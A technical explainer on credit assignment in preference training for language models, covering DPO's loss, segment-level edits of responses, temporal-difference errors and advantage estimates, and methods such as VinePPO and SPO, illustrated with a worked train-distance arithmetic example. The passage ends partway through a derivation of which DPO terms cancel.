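# Segment-level preference signals and credit assignment from partial edits of a response

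## Preference training and the credit assignment problem

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model. Developers first train the model to imitate single texts, then give it pairs of answers to the same request, with the better answer labeled. The label applies to the whole answer and doesn't show which sentence, number or phrase made it better. Working out how much each part of a response contributed to its final result is called credit assignment, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. One proposed remedy is to change only the flawed part of an answer and train the model on the contrast between the two versions.

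### How a language model writes

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on this kind of training, describes generation as one repeated act: given the tokens so far, the model predicts the next one. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

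Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $T$ is its length in tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The model being trained is written $\pi$ and called the policy, a reinforcement-learning term for, in this case, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

Suppose a policy must calculate how far a train travels at 60 km/h for 3 hours and then at 40 km/h for 2 hours. It writes "60×3=180" and then "40×2=", where it gives "80" a probability of 0.9 and "90" a probability of 0.05. Most samples will be right, but the policy will occasionally sample "90". That token becomes part of the context for everything after it, and unless the policy checks its work, the most likely next line is "180+90=270", which is 10 km too high. *TokenRatio* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which small errors in early tokens cascade through later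 decisions.

### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes the usual method, in which developers sample two responses from a model and ask people which is better. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a strong language model now judges the responses in most of the popular datasets.

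Turning such verdicts into training takes a model of how verdicts arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and applies equally well to chess players. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

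The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

The older way of using this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two parts. Developers train a separate reward model to produce the scores, then train the policy to earn high ones, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model. The derivation, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full, starts from the best possible policy for the RLHF objective:

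$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the ideal policy takes the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and tilts it towards high-reward responses. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against the policy, and $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards, and solving it for the reward gives

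$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of the ideal one gives each response an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference probability:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

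where both probabilities are those of the response $y$ given the prompt $x$.

The DPO loss depends on how far the implicit reward of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[-\log \sigma(m)], \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for winning), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for losing). $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The margin $m$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small by making the margin large.

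At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. When the margin reaches 2, the loss falls to about 0.127. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 between the two log ratios, which is a much larger change for a three-line answer than for an essay.

### One label and many differences

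Suppose the policy answers the train question again, with "The train covers 180 km, then 80 km, so it goes 260 km in all." An annotator prefers this answer to the three equations, presumably because 260 is correct. But this answer also has units and full sentences, which the equations lack, so the preference could just as well reflect a liking for prose as for correct multiplication.

The loss cannot separate the two explanations. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

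$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the log ratio of policy to reference probability for the token at position $t$, given all the text before it. The label applies only to the totals, so a margin of 2 produces the same loss of 0.127 whether it comes from "80" and "260" or from "The train covers" and "km".

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that describe pictures, writes the difference between a chosen and a rejected response as $Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$. Here $Y_p$ is the behaviour that people really prefer, $Y_s$ is a shallow feature that happens to go along with the chosen responses in the data, such as a favourite word, and $Y_n$ is random variation in how people and models phrase the same thing. In the train pair, $Y_p$ is the correct product. Whether the prose belongs to $Y_s$ or $Y_n$ depends on the rest of the dataset. If prose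 is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, its effect cancels out over many pairs, and training just needs more of them. If prose is more common in the chosen responses, the policy learns to write prose, and more data of the same kind will not fix this.

A rejected response can also contain correct steps, such as "60×3=180". *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) gives this as a reason for DPO's weakness on long mathematical solutions, because rejecting the whole solution can penalise the sound steps before the error. In the train response, even the last line is a correct addition, but of the wrong quantities.

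Credit assignment is harder in longer responses. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) points to safety violations within extended reasoning, which a label on the whole response does little to locate. In emotional-support conversations, the effect of an early clarifying question may become apparent only several turns later, according to *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026). The labels also become less reliable, because one sampled response is rarely better than the other in every respect.

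Whole-response labels are still useful despite these problems. Lambert notes that Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and many other popular models were trained with DPO or one of its variants. The complaint is better read as a claim that models need too many pairs to learn each lesson and also learn lessons nobody intended.

### Segments

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) assign credit to short runs of tokens that are complete in meaning. They start a new segment wherever the model's next-token predictions become markedly less certain. They argue that single tokens are too fine a unit for credit, while whole responses are too coarse. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, for example, contains fragments such as "Brit", "ce" and "cod", and what such a fragment contributes depends on the tokens that follow it.

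A segment, then, is a contiguous run of tokens within a response: a phrase, a sentence or a reasoning step. *HiPO* (2026) marks each one by the positions of its first and last tokens, which is all the definition requires. The text before the segment is its prefix and the text after it is its suffix, so any response breaks up as

$$y = u \,\|\, z \,\|\, v$$

with prefix $u$, segment $z$, suffix $v$, and $\|$ for joining end to end. In the train response, if $z$ is "40×2=90", then $u$ is "60×3=180" and $v$ is "180+90=270".

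The choice of segment boundaries depends partly on what annotators can agree on. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark errors in long answers, with 300 examples given to two workers each. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim. Wu and colleagues therefore used the sentence as the unit for factual errors and a smaller unit, split at commas and semicolons, for irrelevance and repetition. They attached missing information to the response as a whole. An omission has no position in the response, so a scheme that assigns credit by segment has to either penalize some segment that is present or apply the penalty to the whole response.

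### Three ways to use one correction

Suppose someone reads the train response, notices the error in the second step and corrects it to "40×2=80". We can make at least three preference pairs from this correction.

| Kind of pair | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Spliced pair | 60×3=180, **40×2=80**, 180+90=270 | 60×3=180, **40×2=90**, 180+90=270 |
| Regenerated pair | 60×3=180, **40×2=80, 180+80=260** | 60×3=180, **40×2=90, 180+90=270** |
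| Single-step pair | (after 60×3=180) **40×2=80** | (after 60×3=180) **40×2=90** |

The spliced pair replaces the segment and keeps the old suffix word for word, so the two responses differ by a single number. But the chosen response now adds a 90 that appears nowhere above it, and still arrives at 270. Grading only the final answers would give both responses the same score.

In the regenerated pair, the policy or another writer continues from the corrected step. The chosen response is coherent and correct, but the label again covers more than one change. A freshly sampled suffix may also introduce differences that the one in the table doesn't, such as spelling out the units or adding a closing sentence.

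The single-step pair ends after the second step, so it has no suffix that could contain errors. *Step-DPO* trains on pairs of this kind, built at the first incorrect step of a solution. These pairs don't show how to continue after a correct step, and building them requires knowing which step was wrong.

How much the choice matters depends on whether the text after an edit relies on the words that were changed. For example, a picture description might read "A woman in a red coat is waiting at a bus stop. A dog is lying at her feet," when the coat is in fact blue. Changing "red" to "blue" is enough to fix the description, because the sentence about the dog doesn't depend on the coat's colour. In a calculation, however, the step "180+90=270" takes its 90 from the step before, so an edit that changes the earlier 90 makes this step wrong.

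The colour example is relatively easy, even among image descriptions. Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct the false segments in descriptions that averaged 64.4 words, and the annotators changed an average of 2.65 segments in each. Wrong colours fall under attributes, which made up 10.0% of the corrections, while objects made up 41.2%. A description that invents a dog may mention it again two sentences later, so replacing only the first mention would make the description inconsistent. An annotator who goes through the whole text can also correct the later mentions, which is presumably one reason for making several corrections per response.

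### Focused signals and faulty pairs

The case for partial edits rests on the claim that they focus the learning signal. Yu and colleagues state, with little qualification, that correcting a segment sends the feedback directly to $Y_p$ and excludes both $Y_s$ and $Y_n$. This is close to true of the two texts, since changing a colour word leaves the style and nearly all of the wording unchanged. It is less secure if one editor writes all the corrections, because that editor's habits then appear on the chosen side of every pair and never on the rejected side, so they could become part of $Y_s$. A narrow difference between two texts also doesn't guarantee a narrow change in the policy. DPO uses the probability of every token in both responses, and an edit can change the probability of later tokens even when those tokens stay the same.

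One objection is that edits create faulty pairs. The fault in the spliced train pair is easy to see because the chosen response contradicts itself, but other faults are harder to see. A correction from a person or a stronger model may be off-policy, meaning text that the current policy is unlikely to write, and practitioners disagree about how much that matters. Lambert reports that work around Tülu 3 in late 2024 found that preference data should include some responses from the model being trained. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams later took chosen responses from one outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and rejected ones from its much smaller sibling, Qwen 3 0.6B. Their theory is that the difference between two responses matters more than who wrote them.

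Both claims could be true for different kinds of text. If edits focus the training signal, a policy should learn more from an edited pair than from an ordinary pair with the same label. If the faults introduced by splicing hurt training, splicing should work well on picture descriptions but badly on arithmetic, and generating a new suffix should recover most of the lost performance.

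## Credit as a change in expected reward

To check whether an edit puts the learning signal on the right words, we need to measure how much each part of a response contributed. In reinforcement learning, a segment's credit is standardly defined as the change it makes in the policy's expected reward by the end of the response.

### Value, advantage and temporal-difference error

Suppose a grader gives a finished response a reward $R$ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with no rewards along the way. Let $s_0$ be the prompt and $s_t$ the prompt plus the first $t$ segments, the latest of which is $z_t$. The value of a prefix is the average final reward over all the ways in which the policy might continue from it:

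$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s_t]$$

The action value $Q(s_{t-1}, z_t)$ is the expected reward if the policy adds segment $z_t$ and then continues as usual. The advantage compares that with what the policy could expect before it wrote the segment:

$$A(s_{t-1}, z_t) = Q(s_{t-1}, z_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) used these quantities in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* to train simulated robots, for which one action can have several outcomes. Text is simpler because adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO*. The action value of a segment is therefore the value of the prefix that ends with it, and its advantage is that value minus the value of the prefix just before the segment.

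Suppose a policy is worse at multiplication than the one in the earlier train example. From the prompt alone it reaches 260 in 60% of its attempts, so the prompt has a value of 0.60. After "60×3=180" the value is 0.65. After "40×2=90" it is only 0.05, since the policy rarely corrects the mistake, but after "40×2=80" it would have been 0.90. These figures are illustrative but consistent. If the policy always writes one of these two second steps, the value of 0.65 before that step means it writes the correct one about 71% of the time.

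The temporal-difference (TD) error at a segment is the reward that arrives there plus the change in value:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is zero until the last segment, where it equals $R$. The value after the end of the response is zero because no more reward can come. The general formula also has a discount factor for delayed rewards, which researchers usually set to 1 for language models. The failed response, which ends in "180+90=270", has TD errors of +0.05, −0.60 and −0.05. The wrong multiplication receives nearly all the blame, and the last line receives a little because it ends the small remaining chance of recovery.

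Over a response of $T$ segments, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t = R - V(s_0)$$

For the failed response, the credits sum to 0 − 0.60 = −0.60. The sum always equals the final reward minus the policy's expected reward at the start, so a method that uses exact values redistributes credit within a response without changing the total.

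This kind of credit depends on the policy. A policy that rechecked every product might have a value of 0.80 even after "40×2=90", so the same error would lower its expected reward only slightly. A correct step can have a negative advantage if it starts a calculation that the policy usually gets wrong. Process reward models, which score intermediate steps, are often trained on labels of correctness, which is a different quantity from advantage.

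### The lambda-weighted estimate

Trainers never know the exact values, so they have to choose how far to trust an estimate of them. Schulman and colleagues' answer is a weighted sum of TD errors, in which a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how much later errors count:

$$\hat{A}_t^{\lambda} = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^{l}\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the segment's own TD error counts. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum telescopes to $R - V(s_{t-1})$, the final reward minus the value before the segment.

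The first step of the failed response did not cause the failure, but its credit varies widely with $\lambda$, from +0.05 at $\lambda = 0$ to about −0.26 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and −0.60 at $\lambda = 1$. The credit at $\lambda = 1$ is still right on average. Of all the responses that begin with "60×3=180", 65% succeed and give that step +0.40, while 35% fail and give it −0.60, for a mean of +0.05. Individual credits at $\lambda = 1$ are noisy, but enough samples will average out the noise. Settings below 1 reduce the noise but introduce a bias if the value estimates are wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem because it can remain even with unlimited data.

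Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common method for training reasoning models, does not estimate value at any point after the prompt. It samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, usually also dividing by the standard deviation. It then assigns the result to every token in that response. In the failed train response, "60×3=180" and "40×2=90" get equal blame on every update, and only comparison with other sampled responses can distinguish them.

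### What an old suffix measures and what a new one measures

We can now say what a comparison between two versions of a segment measures. Let $u$ be the prefix, $z^+$ the corrected segment and $z^-$ the original. If the policy writes a new continuation after each version, the expected difference in reward is

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, z^+)}[R(u, z^+, v)] - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, z^-)}[R(u, z^-, v)]$$

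which is $Q(u, z^+) - Q(u, z^-)$, the difference in action value. In the train example it is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. That is also the difference between the two advantages, +0.25 and −0.60, since both share the baseline of 0.65.

A single pair of continuations is noisier than the average. If the samples are independent, the corrected version succeeds and the original fails in 85.5% of pairs, the two tie in 14%, and the original wins in 0.5%. A trainer who labels pairs by outcome and discards ties will therefore get very few reversed labels here, but would get many more for a segment that changes the value by only a few points.

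Keeping the old suffix $v$ measures something else:

$$\Delta_{\text{old}}(v) = R(u, z^+, v) - R(u, z^-, v)$$

For the spliced train pair, the difference is 0 because both versions end in 270. The difference is zero for any shared suffix that contains the final answer if the grader scores only that answer.

Adding and subtracting one term shows how the two measurements are related:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, z^-)}[\Delta_{\text{old}}(v)]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, z^+)}[R(u, z^+, v)] - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, z^-)}[R(u, z^+, v)]}_{\text{effect through the suffix}}$$

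The direct effect of an edit is the gain in expected reward when the text after it is unchanged. The effect through the suffix is the gain from having the continuation follow from the correction instead of the error. In the arithmetic example, the direct effect is 0 and the whole gain of 0.85 comes through the suffix.

The two measurements agree when the reward is a sum over segments, $R(u, z, v) = f(u, z) + g(u, v)$, and the suffix is equally good on average after either version. The first condition makes the direct effect equal to $f(u, z^+) - f(u, z^-)$ whichever suffix the editor keeps, and the second makes the other term zero. The picture description with the wrong coat colour nearly meets both conditions. If a grader awards a point for each true sentence, changing "red" to "blue" earns a point whatever comes next, and the policy is presumably no better at describing the dog after "blue"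 than after "red".

The old suffix then has an advantage, because the dog sentence is identical in both responses and cancels out, so the scores of the spliced pair always differ by exactly one point. If the policy instead regenerates the sentence after each version and gets it right 80% of the time, then in 16% of pairs the corrected description will get the dog wrong while the original gets it right, and the two will tie at one point each.

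When the conditions fail, the TD errors show where the damage lands:

| Response | 60×3=180 | Second step | Last line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ending in 270 | +0.05 | −0.60 | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Regenerated, ending in 260 | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Spliced, ending in 270 | +0.05 | +0.25 | −0.90 | −0.60 |

The correction in the spliced response raises the expected reward by 0.25. The retained line then lowers it by 0.90, because it gives a wrong answer after a prefix that would probably have led to the correct one, 260. In a spliced preference pair, this line is part of the chosen response.

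A single-step pair has no outcome of its own, so its label has to come from a judgement about the step or from an estimate of the two action values.

### Reward redistribution, hindsight and luck

In *RUDDER* (2018), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues prove that when rewards are delayed, TD learning can need a number of updates that is exponential in the length of the delay. To address this, they redistribute the final reward over the steps that led to it. The best policies stay the same as long as the total reward for each sequence does, so even a poor redistribution is safe in that sense. Under the best redistribution, the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every step. They show that this happens exactly when the expected reward at each step equals the difference between consecutive action values. For text, this difference is the TD error with exact values, except in how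 the first step treats the initial value.

For edits, this is an argument for single-step pairs. If a step's redistributed reward already includes its effect on everything that follows, a comparison can stop at the end of the step without losing anything. The redistributed reward first has to be found, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues do by training a network to predict the final reward at every point in a sequence and taking the differences between successive predictions. They also describe an "explaining away" problem, in which later states can contain all the information about the reward, so the steps that caused it receive no credit. Text is prone to this problem because a line such as "180+90=270" can be enough to predict that the answer is wrong, regardless of where the 90 came from.

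*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), by Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, turns the problem around. Instead of predicting the outcome from an action, they start with the outcome and estimate how likely it is that the policy had taken a particular action. Call that probability $h(z \mid s, R)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(z \mid s, R)}{\pi(z \mid s)} = \frac{P(R \mid s, z)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

A ratio $\pi/h$ of 1 means the action was irrelevant to the outcome. The advantage is the average of $(1 - \pi/h)\,R$ over continuations from the action, so an action gets no credit for a reward that the policy's other choices would have produced just as often.

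For the train example, the formula gives the same advantages as before. When the right second step leads to success, the ratio is 0.90/0.65, and the step gets a credit of 0.28. It succeeds 90% of the time, so its average credit is +0.25. The wrong step gets 0 whenever the response fails, because the formula multiplies by a reward of 0. All its negative credit comes from the one attempt in twenty that succeeds anyway, which gets −12. This averages to −0.60, but a trainer would need many attempts to estimate it reliably. Grading failures as −1 and successes as 0 would avoid this particular problem.

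The Bayes identity is more useful for edits if we replace the reward with the suffix. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention the option of conditioning on part of the future trajectory, and for a kept suffix the relevant ratio is $\pi(v \mid u, z^+)\,/\,\pi(v \mid u, z^-)$. The ratio should be close to 1 for the sentence about the dog. It is tiny for "180+90=270", because the policy would hardly ever write that line after "40×2=80". Computing the ratio takes only two passes of the policy over the text, so an editor could check whether a suffix depends on the edited segment before deciding to keep it. A low ratio can also result from a harmless change of style, so the check would reject some usable pairs.

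Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate skill from luck. In their example, Alice plays football badly, but her team wins because of a strong teammate she has never met. Ordinary training would reinforce everything Alice did. They instead use a baseline that accounts for the teammate's strength. Since the team was likely to win anyway, Alice's play gets almost no credit. The baseline can include the teammate's strength because Alice's play didn't cause it. They prove that using hindsight information leaves the training signal unbiased, and no noisier than before, if the information is independent of the action given the state. Otherwise, the estimate needs a correction, which diverges when the information rules out an action that the policy could have taken.

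An old suffix is this kind of hindsight information. The dog sentence is like the teammate, but "180+90=270" is a consequence of the step being examined and nearly rules out the alternative, so keeping it holds constant something the edit should have changed.

Mesnard and colleagues also distinguish "what would happen if" from "what would have happened if". Sampling fresh continuations answers the first question. To answer the second, one would change the segment, keep the same luck and let everything else follow. For a language model, the luck is the series of random draws that picks each token, so one could regenerate the suffix with the same draws. The words would then change only where the new segment changes the probabilities enough. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests this idea outside language, in a 100-step task where the reward depends on the last action in one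 branch and on a coin toss in the other. When the rewards were very noisy, its method beat every baseline, because the real and imagined runs shared the same noise, which cancelled out. It had no such lead when the noise was lower.

### Why learned value estimates miss the important step

Values traditionally come from a critic, a second network that reads a prefix and predicts the reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, trains a critic alongside the policy, typically starting from a copy of the language model. *Le Critique* (2026) describes how the field has since moved to methods such as GRPO, which don't need a second large model and often perform better when the critic fits poorly.

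Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critic estimated value poorly when they trained DeepSeekMath 7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the MATH collection of competition problems. They estimated the true value at each reasoning step by sampling 256 continuations, then had the critic score five possible next steps from the same prefix. For most of training, it gave the best step the highest score little more often than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. Yet the critics did well on the usual check, explaining between 70% and 90% of the variance in returns.

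Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation that fits both findings. Critics distinguish good responses from bad ones quite well but give nearly the same prediction all the way through a response, a failure they call value flattening. Part of the cause is in the loss. PPO with a single reward at the end commonly trains the critic towards that reward at every token. If the critic predicts $\hat V_t$ at token $t$ and its predictions over the response average $\mu$, the loss splits in two:

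$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(R-\hat V_t)^2}_{\text{loss}} = \underbrace{(R-\mu)^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(\hat V_t-\mu)^2}_{\text{spread around the average}}$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any difference between them adds to the loss. On the failed train response, a critic that predicts the true values 0.60, 0.65 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.262, while one that predicts their average, 0.433, at every point has a loss of 0.188. With unlimited data, the true values would still have the lowest average loss, because other responses from the same prefixes succeed. But a language model's critic is rarely trained on the same long prefix twice. Neighbouring prefixes also share nearly all their tokens, and Li and colleagues find that training on them changes the critic's weights in similar directions.

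They trained the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus a fourth near the end of long responses. The critic's error at the first three points fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter version gained only 2 percentage points over PPO. The spacing of the points seems to matter more than their number, because training the critic at three random points gave a score of 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO.

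Critics may also have a limit that no training schedule removes. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that a critic has to compute its value estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers, whereas working out the value of a prefix can be as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. For example, the critic has to check the multiplication to detect that "40×2=90" is a fatal error, and it may have to finish a half-written proof to determine its value.

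### Estimating value with rollouts

The alternative is to let the policy finish the response several times and count the successes. Restarting a language model partway through a response only requires feeding in the prefix again, whereas a robot would need the world returned to an earlier state. VinePPO samples $K$ rollouts (usually nine) from each boundary between reasoning steps and takes their mean reward as the value at that point. Every token in a step then gets the value at the end of the step minus the value at its start. The rest of PPO is unchanged, and the extra rollouts are used only to estimate values.

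Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO and other methods on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both datasets, for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter one. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. Increasing the number of rollouts from one to three and then nine raised accuracy. Since VinePPO and PPO differ only in their value estimates, these results are good evidence that better credit assignment helps.

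Nine rollouts still give a rough measurement. In the train example, the drop of 0.60 at the wrong multiplication is large compared with its standard error of about 0.17, but the rise of 0.05 at the first step is too small to detect with a standard error of about 0.23. Measuring that rise to within 0.025 would take around 750 rollouts at each boundary. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps have little or no advantage, so this imprecision is less of a problem than it seems. Nine rollouts can find the few steps with large effects, though the small credits on the others are mostly noise.

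*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025), or SPO, by Guo, Xu and colleagues, reduces computation by using fewer boundaries. It defines a segment's advantage as the value at its end minus the value at its start, and a segment need not be a complete step. The chain version, for short solutions, defines cutpoints as tokens to which the policy gave a low probability. The reasoning could have gone another way at these points, so the value is more likely to change there. This version ends a segment after every five cutpoints and uses nine rollouts to estimate the value at each boundary. The policy update applies the segment's advantage only to the low-probability tokens and masks out the rest.

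On long solutions even this takes a lot of compute, so the tree version trains on its rollouts instead of discarding them. In the main experiments, the policy generates six different 30-token segments after the prompt, six more after each of those, and six complete endings after each of the resulting 36 prefixes, for a total of 216 finished responses. A segment's value is the average of the values below it in the tree. Its advantage is its value minus the mean value of its siblings, the other segments that follow the same prefix. Each group of siblings is in effect a set of alternative edits at one position, each followed by new suffixes.

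Guo and colleagues report 56.7% on GSM8K for the chain version with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, against 45.7% for GRPO. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the segment values. Without the mask, which skips tokens the policy was already sure of, the chain version still scores 55.0%, so the values help a good deal on their own. But adding the same mask to GRPO, with no intermediate values, raises its score to 53.6%, which recovers 7.9 of the 11 points. In their tests, segments of two cutpoints did slightly better than segments of five, and segments of a hundred did much worse, so very fine divisions seem to add little.

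The tree version also shows its largest gains under a restrictive condition, in this case a tight token limit. On MATH500, a 500-problem test set, it scores 73.6% against 62.0% for GRPO with a limit of 2,000 tokens (2K), and 82.8% against 75.2% at 4K. At 32K the scores are 84.8% and 84.0%, and the model scored 83.8% before any of this training. The method evidently taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens, which is useful, but there is little sign that the model learned to solve more problems.

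### Tests and alternatives from 2026

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) independently compared SPO's tree version with GRPO on ten benchmarks and found a smaller advantage for SPO. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the two methods were close on olympiad problems, at 25.1% and 25.0%, and on most of the other benchmarks. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, SPO did better on physics and worse on strategic questions and materials science. However, each method had only about eight rollouts per prompt, which left SPO's tree with few results to average.

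Samanta and colleagues' method makes the comparison at only one position. After the policy produces a failed solution, it returns to one of the steps and writes four new continuations from there. Training compares these four and leaves the shared prefix out of the update, so this group does not penalize correct early steps. All steps within a continuation still get the same score.

The method's performance depends heavily on where it resets. Resetting at a random step does about as well as GRPO. Resetting at what the policy takes to be its first wrong step gives the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo, although some of these leads are within the wide margins over three runs. Samanta and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. If only a fraction $p$ of the prefixes that the policy reaches offer a much better next step, restricting resets to those prefixes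 cuts the samples needed by a factor of $1/p^2$, or 25 when $p$ is one in five. Sampling new suffixes does measure the change in expected reward, but at a random position that change is often close to zero. *InT* (2026) avoids value estimates by having the model compare its failed attempt with a reference solution and propose a replacement for the faulty step.

*Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) avoids rollouts. It replaces a span of reasoning with filler tokens, leaves the rest of the text in place, and measures how far the log probability of the final answer falls. Spans that cause a large fall get more weight in training. On GSM8K, this raised the final accuracy of three small models by 0.8 to 1.1 points, but only one of the gains was statistically significant. Giving the most weight to the spans that caused the smallest fall did worse than uniform weights on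 all three models, which suggests that the measurement contains some information about which spans matter.

However, it measures how much the answer depends on a step, not whether the step is wrong. In the failed train response, the answer 270 depends on "60×3=180" as well as on "40×2=90", so the correct product can also receive extra blame. And if the filler covers "40×2=90" but leaves "180+90=270", the model can still read 270 off the last line, so the wrong step may look unimportant. The spliced pair had the same problem. A 2026 survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives a related warning that when a model predicts how a changed run would have continued, the scores reflect that model's predictions unless someone checks them against real reruns, and a different model would measure something else.

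Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, derive token weights from the gradient of a reward model, which indicates how its score would respond to a small change at each position. One backward pass computes the gradient for a whole response. In general chat training, the method beat GRPO on all four of their measures for two model families. The gradient is a local estimate that holds the rest of the sampled response fixed, so it doesn't account for how a different word would have changed the continuation. The weights, like those Khandoga and colleagues use, are also always positive, so a good step in a response that scores below its group's average can be penalized less than other steps but never rewarded.

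*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) allows both positive and negative credit within one response. Reasoning models often state an answer and then go on thinking, so the method ends a segment at each stated answer and gives the segment positive credit if that answer is correct and negative credit if it is wrong. This provides a crude value estimate without rollouts, but it would not help with the train response, which states only one answer. On four mathematics benchmarks, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 56.95% with GRPO to 57.48%, and from 58.13% with a variant called Dr. GRPO to 59.45%, though in the second comparison it lost 2.8 points on one benchmark. In the ablations, the largest effect came from a different component, which gives partial reward to a whole response that reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Removing this component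 lowered the score by 2.9 points, leaving the model below its score before training.

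## What the DPO loss learns from two responses that differ in one place

The TD errors show that the damage in the spliced train response is in its last line, but DPO does not compute TD errors. It learns from the probabilities of all the tokens in both responses, so we need to know which of these cancel when the responses overlap and how the rest change the policy.

### Which terms cancel

Let the chosen response be $u\,\|\,z^+\,\|\,v^+$ and the rejected one $u\,\|\,z^-\,\|\,v^-$, and let $\rho$ stand for the log ratio of policy to reference probability, given all the text before. The margin then splits into three parts:

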